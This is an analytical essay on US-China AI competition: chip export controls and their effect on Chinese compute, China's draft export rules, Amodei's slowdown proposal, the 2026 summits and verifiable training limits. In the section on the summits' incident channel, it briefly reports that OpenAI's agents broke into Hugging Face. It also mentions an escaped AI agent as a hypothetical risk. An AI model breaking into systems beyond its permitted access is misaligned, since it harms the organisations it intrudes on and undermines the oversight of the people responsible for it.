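### Taiwan and the difference between culture and government

Taiwan is good evidence that the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese culture are distinct, though people who fear a Chinese lead sometimes conflate them when they talk about "Chinese values". Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with mainland China, yet it has competitive elections, a free press and far more room for dissent. It was a dictatorship until the late 1980s, so its government changed radically while its people kept the same heritage.

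Taiwan is much smaller than the mainland and has a different history, including fifty years of Japanese rule and a long dependence on the United States, so its becoming a democracy doesn't show that China will. But it does suggest that the worry about a Chinese lead should be about one-party rule, which makes timing important. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2027 can reasonably judge China by its present leaders. By 2045 Xi Jinping would be 92, and either China or the United States could have a very different system.

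### What surveys of values can show

A survey on whether wrongdoers deserve endless suffering is one of the few direct comparisons of public values. Researchers asked people in several countries about statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such views, compared with 10–14% of Americans. This surprised some people, who had expected belief in hell to make Americans more punitive.

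The data need careful handling because only 1,084 of the 2,980 people in the full online sample passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency. An early reading of the unfiltered answers suggested that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Filtering reduced that 58% to 10%. The designers say their main result stayed much the same with or without the filter. To count, a respondent had to choose "forever" from eleven possible durations and also agree with other questions, and few people answering at random would do both.

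If each country supplied about 200 usable answers, a difference such as 17% against 12% could plausibly be due to chance. Online volunteers may also differ from the rest of the population, and a translated question about hell may mean something different to people who grew up without the idea.

Even a perfect survey of the public would have limited value here. If a few leaders controlled the AI, their values would matter much more than the public's. If power remained widely shared, people could still change their minds, and a large majority in both countries would reject eternal torture.

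### How much an American lead would be worth

The main advantage of an American lead is that a small group seems less likely to end up in control. As an illustration, suppose a pluralist future has a value of 1, a future under a small group of any nationality 0.5, and an AI takeover 0. If there is no takeover, and a small group gains control 60% of the time under a Chinese lead and 30% under an American one, a Chinese lead is worth 0.7 on average and an American lead 0.85.

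An American lead is clearly better on these numbers, but racing to secure it could cancel the benefit. If racing added an 18% chance of AI takeover, the whole benefit would disappear, since 0.85 × 0.82 is about 0.7. If the chance of a small group gaining control in the United States were 50% instead of 30%, an added takeover risk of only about 7% would cancel the benefit. Safeguards against a coup in Washington or in an American AI company therefore affect how much risk it makes sense to take to stay ahead of China.

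## What export controls do under short and long timelines

The US government tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by restricting chip exports. These controls reduce Chinese compute soon after they take effect, but they also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make or buy chips at home. They could therefore widen the American lead if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but narrow the lead if it arrives much later.

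### How a rule becomes a smaller model

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, limits how powerful a chip can be before its seller needs a licence. One of its measures is total processing performance (TPP), which The National Law Review explains. It is based on how fast a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total:

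TPP = 2 × (such operations per second, in trillions) × (bits per operation).

An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A company needs a licence to ship a chip above the limit to China, and under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse to grant one. The Chinese buyer then has fewer or weaker chips, so it has to train smaller models, spend longer on training, or run fewer experiments. It also can't serve as many customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, did well on tests but ran so slowly that the company publicly acknowledged the complaints.

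The link between compute and model capability is the weakest in this chain. The United States has added about seven times as much compute as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

### Where computing power gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

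Nvidia also sold chips to China legally by designing weaker ones that stayed just under the American limits. About a million Nvidia chips reached the country legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and memory before new rules took effect, rented chips abroad, and found algorithms that needed less compute. Those algorithms keep saving compute even after the stockpiles run out or become obsolete.

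Commey argues that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no substitute for it, and the same is true of chips. A Chinese military project that needed a few thousand chips could probably get them from Huawei or smugglers, but a company that wanted several hundred thousand in one place would find it much harder. Controls are therefore probably better at slowing the training of frontier models than at keeping AI out of Chinese weapons, even though they were originally meant to restrain China's military modernisation.

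### American rules since October 2022

The first broad rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and computers, along with supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced that speed and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. A year later the Bureau replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly how much processing a chip does for its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the 2023 version covered more chipmaking machines and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them.

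| Date | Main change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking supplies going to China | Nvidia designed weaker chips for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter chip tests, more machines and more countries | Chinese companies rented more chips abroad |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and equipment | Samsung stopped selling high-bandwidth memory to China |
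| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with licences for chip exports worldwide | The Trump administration declined to enforce it |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule, covering firms that blacklisted companies own | Washington suspended it after six weeks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips like the H200 | Beijing blocked most of the imports |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing operators have until February 2027 to get permission |

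The diffusion rule was the most direct attempt to decide where people could build AI. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips, with an exemption for 18 allies and caps for many other countries. Companies from the United States and some allied countries could get general approval to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

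One reason for the rule was how quickly places such as Malaysia were building data centres. Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, according to a guest in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026, which also ended the control on model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

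### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the controls. Officials now review applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. To get a license, the seller has to show that American customers won't face delays, and it can't ship more than half as much to China as to those customers. An American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

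By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to bring them in.

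An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips equal more than a fifth of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Beijing's own policy was keeping out nearly as much compute as smugglers had brought in through 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The November 2026 rule closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the wording didn't expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time. The Bureau now says the wording always covered this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had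 urged Congress to give it more authority. That history makes the rule more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to The National Law Review, a foreign data centre operator needs permission to start using them to give a Chinese company more computing power than the threshold allows. Chip sellers have to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, officials presume that the seller knew about the Chinese customer unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese firms to have their chip designs manufactured at foreign factories.

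The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. So a Chinese company might still rent American chips there. That would weaken the restriction, but it would leave the machines where the US government could cut off access.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Match Act would force American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one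 every year for half a century.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The bans would cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, as Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports.

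ChinaTalk identifies three thresholds in the draft, any of which would bring a model's parameters and private technical details under licensing. The first is training that takes at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached it by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The second is 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had passed, including Kimi K3. This threshold covers large mixture-of-experts models that the first can miss. The third is a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use, but the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use. The Straits Times ties the 2-trillion threshold to models trained on "important data", so the draft may cover fewer models than ChinaTalk suggests.

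America withholds chips and machines that China needs to build AI, while China's draft rules mostly cover finished AI technology and designs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it wouldn't take Kimi K3 away from American users. American developers also don't need Chinese models to keep training their own. The draft would matter more if China led in AI, because Beijing could use such rules to keep the leading models in China.

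Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft rules came out, which gives officials information about who is sending what abroad. A transfer of control to a foreign owner also requires registration, so moving a start-up to Singapore and then selling it, as Manus's founders tried to do, would no longer avoid the export rules.

### When controls could start to help China

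Suppose that without American controls China would hold 50% as much compute as the United States, and that this ratio would stay constant. With controls it starts at 15%, but Chinese chipmakers then expand so quickly that the ratio grows by 25% a year. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The ratio with controls is 0.15 × 1.25ᵗ after t years, and it reaches 50% when

t = ln(0.50 / 0.15) / ln(1.25) ≈ 5.4 years.

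For the first 5.4 years, the controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. After that, they leave it with more if the growth continues. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until the controls stop reducing China's compute |
|---|---|
| Original illustration | 5.4 |
| Ratio without controls is 30% | 3.1 |
| Ratio without controls is 70% | 6.9 |
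| Ratio with controls starts at 5% | 10.3 |
| Ratio with controls starts at 25% | 3.1 |
| Ratio with controls grows 15% a year | 8.6 |
| Ratio with controls grows 40% a year | 3.6 |
| Ratio without controls also grows, by 10% a year | 9.4 |
| Ratio without controls also grows, by 25% a year | Never |

Stricter controls postpone the reversal by lowering the starting point, as long as they don't also make Chinese chipmaking grow faster. The last two rows matter most for the debate. If Chinese chipmaking would have grown just as fast without controls, then controls have no long-run downside in compute, however fast it grows.

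China's compute relative to America's would differ greatly across Forethought's three dates for the automation of AI research. In a projection that starts at the end of 2026, China would have 19% of American compute at the end of 2027 with export controls and 50% without them. With controls, and with that percentage growing by a quarter each year, China would have 112% of American compute by the end of 2035 and more than ten times as much as the United States by 2045. The size of the 2045 figure is a good reason not to extend 25% annual growth that far.

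The starting ratio of 15% is close to the one-to-seven ratio of compute added since 2022. The 50% is harder to check, because nobody can observe a world without controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced compute as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. If Nvidia could sell H200s freely, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, which means China would get 15% to 83% as much new compute as the United States. The result depends on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt less precise number formats that let new chips run faster. So 50% is possible, as is almost any other figure in that range.

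The growth assumption doesn't match recent history. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If American purchases grow at that rate, Chinese purchases would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year for the ratio to rise by 25% a year. Even the twentyfold growth projected for CXMT's high-bandwidth memory over about three years is about 2.7-fold a year.

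Chinese growth could still overtake American growth once the American build-out slows or Chinese factories improve. If the ratio stayed at 15% until the end of 2030 and then grew by 25% a year, the controls would keep reducing Chinese compute until 2036.

### Whether China would have made its own chips anyway

Before American controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since described the company's share as essentially zero. Nvidia's decline there gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who had little reason to buy from them before. Some American officials worried about this and, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, came to think that allowing H200 sales could slow China's push for chip independence.

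Beijing's response is evidence against that hope. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier given a similar explanation. Both men had an interest in presenting the problem as China's choice, but the chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing was willing to go without a lot of compute to protect its chipmakers.

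China's refusal doesn't show that it would have behaved the same way if there had never been controls. By 2026 Chinese leaders had seen Washington restrict Nvidia's chips, allow some of them, and change its mind again, so they had good reason to think that Washington might later cut off any supply they accepted. Lifting a control may not undo the distrust it caused.

Earlier evidence suggests that China wanted technological independence regardless of US restrictions. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that China's 13th Five-Year Plan made technological self-reliance a national priority in 2016. The Institute for Progress also thinks China will keep building its chip industry whatever the United States does. But Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the restrictions seem to have encouraged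 Chinese firms to replace foreign technology. These findings are compatible, since a country can pursue a long-standing plan faster after losing access to imports.

Memory shortages and poor manufacturing yields limit Huawei's output, so extra orders won't raise it much this year. But those orders can pay for new factories, and they give developers a reason to fix the software that makes Huawei's chips hard to use.

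A ban on selling finished chips to China lowers its present stock of compute but creates a market for Chinese chips, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for Chinese factories to serve that market. In the illustration, the chip ban mainly lowers the starting ratio and may raise the growth rate, while the machine ban mainly lowers the growth rate. Under long timelines, controls on machines therefore matter more than controls on chips, at least until Chinese firms can make the machines themselves. Most of the best machines come from allied countries, so the Match Act could have more influence on the 2030s than any of the chip rules.

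### What Chinese developers expect

The newest evidence that controls cause delays comes from people inside Chinese companies. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The same source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027 and said computing available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

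If the time between releases doubled and each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. A company that had been three months behind and keeping pace would be nine months behind a year later. That would be a large effect from one rule, but it depends on the company losing all its overseas computing, and US officials will decide case by case whether existing data centres can go on serving Chinese customers. The sources were also anonymous, and a developer might exaggerate its difficulties if it wanted investors or Beijing to help.

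Defences against distillation, as well as limits on chips, can delay Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed better defences against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to slow the later training that improves existing models, and limits on rented computing to slow the huge initial training runs behind flagship models (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). We can't tell from a late release alone how much each contributed to the delay.

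Signs of a compute shortage appeared before the latest rule. In testimony supporting export controls, David Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute. These leaders had less reason than American lobbyists to exaggerate to American officials, though they might have wanted more support from their own government.

The same news also supports the substitution argument. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors, which it had avoided doing by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the Chinese industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, considers 2027 critical because it should become clear that year whether Chinese systems can sustain long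 training runs at close to Western performance. This is still in doubt, as DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips.

### Controls and open models

Controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to share their models. Jin and colleagues studied how often developers made their own copies of software projects related to language models. Around major American policy changes, the average weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around rules that directly restricted compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also moved towards methods that need less compute.

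The comparison with American developers rules out some explanations, such as a rise in interest that affected everyone equally, but it doesn't establish that the controls caused the change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese companies then had a strong reason to build language models regardless of their chip supply. China's government had also promoted open source before the controls.

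A chip shortage could plausibly favour openness, because a company that can't get enough chips to serve its users can publish its model's parameters and let others run it. According to Mint, DeepSeek may have trouble buying Nvidia chips, but an American company that hosts DeepSeek's models doesn't. The shortage then limits the developer's income more than the spread of its technology.

If export controls do push Chinese companies towards releasing open models, the controls create a safety risk that a comparison of chip stocks leaves out, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

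### Whether controls reduce the danger

Export controls can keep America ahead without making AI safer. A wider lead gives American developers more time for caution, as the race models show, but it improves safety only if they use that time. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI advantages fade within months and are therefore a poor reason to give up safety rules. The same reasoning applies to export controls, which add little safety if they extend the lead by six months and American companies use those months to race one another.

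Controls could also change how the other side sees the race. In the two-team model described earlier, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, capped at 1. A control that increased both the lead and the enmity by 50% would leave the leader no safer. Nobody has measured either effect, but China's standards committee already lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety. A Chinese government that believed America wanted to dominate it would also have less reason to accept second place.

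If substitution works as in the illustration, controls might create a dangerous close race. China would draw level with the United States after about 8.5 years, instead of staying at 50% of the US level as it would have without controls. This is a serious objection to controls for someone who expects transformative AI in the mid-2030s, but it depends on the unproven assumption that controls make Chinese chipmaking grow much faster.

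One alternative would be to sell chips now and stop when an intelligence explosion seemed close. Suppose China had half as much compute as the United States when sales stopped and could add nothing itself. If American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would have 20% as much after one year and 8% after two. The plan might work in a slow transition, and it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers until sales stopped. In a fast transition, the chips already in China could be enough, and Washington would have to recognise the right moment and act within weeks, when its export rules have usually taken much longer. China might also foresee the cut-off and build up its own chip industry anyway.

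Renting computing to Chinese companies would leave the United States with more control than selling them chips. A data centre operator can cut off a customer within a day, but chips that have reached China are hard to recover. If the aim is to be able to slow dangerous training at short notice, supervised renting could be safer than forcing these companies onto Huawei's chips, though it would give them more compute in the meantime.

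If transformative AI arrives before about 2030, the evidence favours export controls for limiting Chinese compute. Domestic production is too small to make up the loss by then, and the reports from Moonshot suggest that the latest restrictions would hurt. The effect of controls on safety is less certain. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s or later, it is uncertain whether controls would reduce or increase Chinese compute, and the case for limiting chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for limiting chips.

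### Controls as something to trade

Washington has already used export controls in bargaining with Beijing. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on certain American blacklists. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, the US government suspended the rule (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). There is no sign that China promised anything about AI safety in return.

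An export control is useful in a bargain about AI only if it restricts something the other side still wants. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that permission to buy older Nvidia chips is worth less to it than Washington might expect. Access to better chips or chipmaking machines would probably be worth more, but it would also help China catch up more. Any such offer should lose value as Chinese firms learn to make their own versions. A government that wants to trade chips for safety commitments therefore has a reason to do it early, whether it expects a short or a long timeline.

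China's draft also gives Beijing something to bargain with. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years China has used the same export list mainly for technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. But new controls can also provoke retaliation. *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (The National, 2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said it was only a matter of time before the United States responded to the draft with its own restrictions. The draft came out about a month after the two governments had agreed to cut some tariffs and start a dialogue on AI.

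The bills before Congress could make American export controls harder to trade away in negotiations. A president can suspend a Commerce Department rule fairly quickly, as the affiliates rule showed, but can't repeal a law. Putting the controls into law might make them more credible to Chinese companies deciding whether to wait for Nvidia chips or switch to Huawei's. It would also leave American negotiators with less to offer if Beijing became willing to accept limits on dangerous AI.

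## How location and timing affect agreements between governments

If Beijing offered to limit dangerous AI in exchange for chips, a deal would require both governments to believe in the danger and agree on a limit they could measure. Each would want a way to catch the other cheating, and the country that was behind would refuse terms that kept it there. In 2026 the two countries' leaders met three times and discussed AI, but they didn't agree to limit what either country may build.

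### Amodei's proposal and China's reply

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

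In the same essay, Amodei urged policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling and distillation, so that democracies kept a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes a passage in which he expected these steps to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet that took its report from China's Global Times, but the passage fits Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he still wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

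Beijing saw Anthropic's call to slow AI as a request for China to slow down while American policy pushed it further behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that the state-owned China Daily called it "self-serving" and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China's Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

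These outlets speak for a government that wants American chips, but their main objection is fair. Amodei's plan makes sense for the United States, since a bigger lead would leave it more room to slow down, but the plan offers China nothing in return for slowing down too. Amodei's tone may also have hurt the chances of cooperation. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study which found that describing an adversary in negative terms makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. The adviser admits that the study didn't test political leaders.

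China didn't reject the subject itself. The China Daily editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and the standards committee published its warning about self-improving AI the same day. In the interview with Trivium China, Kendra Schaefer says Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

The American government also rejected a slowdown. After the September summit, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So neither country's government supported Amodei's third step.

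### What the summits produced

| Meeting in 2026 | What came out of it on AI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A plan for a formal dialogue between governments | Subjects and dates |
| September, Washington | The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | A starting date for the channel and a definition of an incident |
| November, Shenzhen | Spoken claims about "joint guardrails" and human control of military AI | A joint text |

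China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue after the May summit (South China Morning Post, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate talks on AI, which is likely to make the talks lean towards export controls. It helps that trade teams meet often and know each other, but they also have tariffs and rare earths to settle, and either side could give up a safety commitment for a better deal on those.

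The September agreement is the firmest because both governments published it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and says the two countries agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese statement, a single page with few details, also mentions the channel and a further dialogue in November. The two leaders also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake.

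The incident channel seems the most useful thing the governments announced. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American military. The channel would be useful whichever country is ahead, and it requires no inspections. But OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in from Hugging Face, and a government can't warn the other side about an incident that nobody has reported to it.

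Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There is no sign that the channel was working by early December.

The results of the November meeting are less clear. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but didn't say what they were. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His statement expresses a wish for future work and doesn't mention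 guardrails.

Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI in two different ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the second could let the drone choose alone once a general had approved the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that the agreement didn't appear in a written statement, so there is no text to show which version is right. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

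No reported account of the three meetings mentions an agreement to limit training, slow development or allow inspections. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its new rule on overseas data centres. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither China's account of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips. The two leaders therefore seem to have left out both what Beijing most wanted and what Amodei most wanted.

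### Whether both sides see the same danger

Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the simplest explanation for China's lack of interest in a slowdown. He says Chinese officials seem to share Chinese companies' view that runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Those companies are trying to go faster to catch up, and a slowdown would hold them back now in exchange for protection that officials don't think they need yet.

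Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed by Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*, thinks Chinese companies take self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. He says they see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American work on alignment and security. If so, they could fear the technology and still not slow down, because they expect someone else to solve those problems first. Zilan Qian, another interviewee, adds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world. They would then see a treaty against a sudden software explosion as addressing an American problem.

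An older survey suggests the opposite difference. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for researchers with first degrees from Asia and 74 years for those with first degrees from North America.

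That result is a poor guide to governments today. Many of the researchers with Asian degrees probably worked in America, and the answers depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast rose from 45 years to 122 when the question was about automating every occupation. The same team's 2023 survey of 2,778 participants is known for a pooled forecast of 2047, which can't show whether the regional gap lasted. Chan also describes different people and a different event. Someone can expect human-level AI within thirty years and still doubt that it will run out of control soon after.

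Beliefs can change, as they did in China over climate change, which *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares with AI. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits because it needed energy to grow. Some Chinese commentators claimed that the West had invented a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, much as the Global Times now describes calls to slow AI. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how warming would affect China. Their 2006 report found that warming already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply, partly by worsening droughts. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan, and the talk of conspiracy stopped, possibly in part because of censorship.

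Chan concludes that Chinese officials will act on AI's large-scale risks when they see them as a threat to China, even if they don't expect superintelligence soon. A joint study by Chinese ministries of what an escaped AI agent could do to Chinese banks or power grids might persuade Beijing more than another American essay about AI risk.

The comparison with climate policy is more encouraging about the direction of change than about its speed. The 2006 report came 18 years after the climate panel was founded. In 2007, President Hu Jintao still argued that rich countries should cut emissions first because they had caused most of the problem and could better afford to. China could make a similar case about AI, since American companies have gone furthest. Clean technology also gave China an export industry and reduced its need for foreign oil, whereas slowing AI would bring no similar benefits.

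With twenty years to negotiate, China could plausibly come to share the American worry for its own reasons. If there were only two years, governments would have to act on what they already believe, unless an accident changed their minds. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a slowdown starts after such a warning. But nobody can plan on an accident frightening enough to persuade both governments to act that doesn't also do irreparable damage.

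Location affects agreements between governments because Chinese developers may worry more once their own models behave as alarmingly as American ones. Until then, they hear about the danger from competitors with a motive to exaggerate. But the American lead is only several months, so this difference in concern may fade without any diplomacy.

### Finding a limit to measure

The computation used to train a single model is the easiest thing to limit. China's draft export rules already use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In the number format developers commonly use for training, an H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. One chip would then do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so reaching the threshold in that time would take roughly 32,000 chips. A training run that size is hard to start by accident, and inspectors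 would have something definite to look for.

An equal limit like this affects the two countries very differently while one is ahead. Chinese models released by late October were well below 10²⁶, so China could sign a cap at that level and continue scaling up for some time, while the leading American companies would probably have to stop at once. A freeze on the number of chips each country owns would instead favour the United States, since it would preserve an American advantage of seven to one or more. If the two countries had similar models and similar stocks of chips, an equal limit would restrict them about equally.

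A fixed cap on computation also weakens with time. Suppose better algorithms let developers do the same work with a third as much computation each year. After two years, a model trained under the cap could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. After twenty years, the cap would restrict almost nothing. A fixed cap could still work for a short agreement, but a long one would need regular revisions, and governments would argue again about who gains each time.

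The 1972 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding more.

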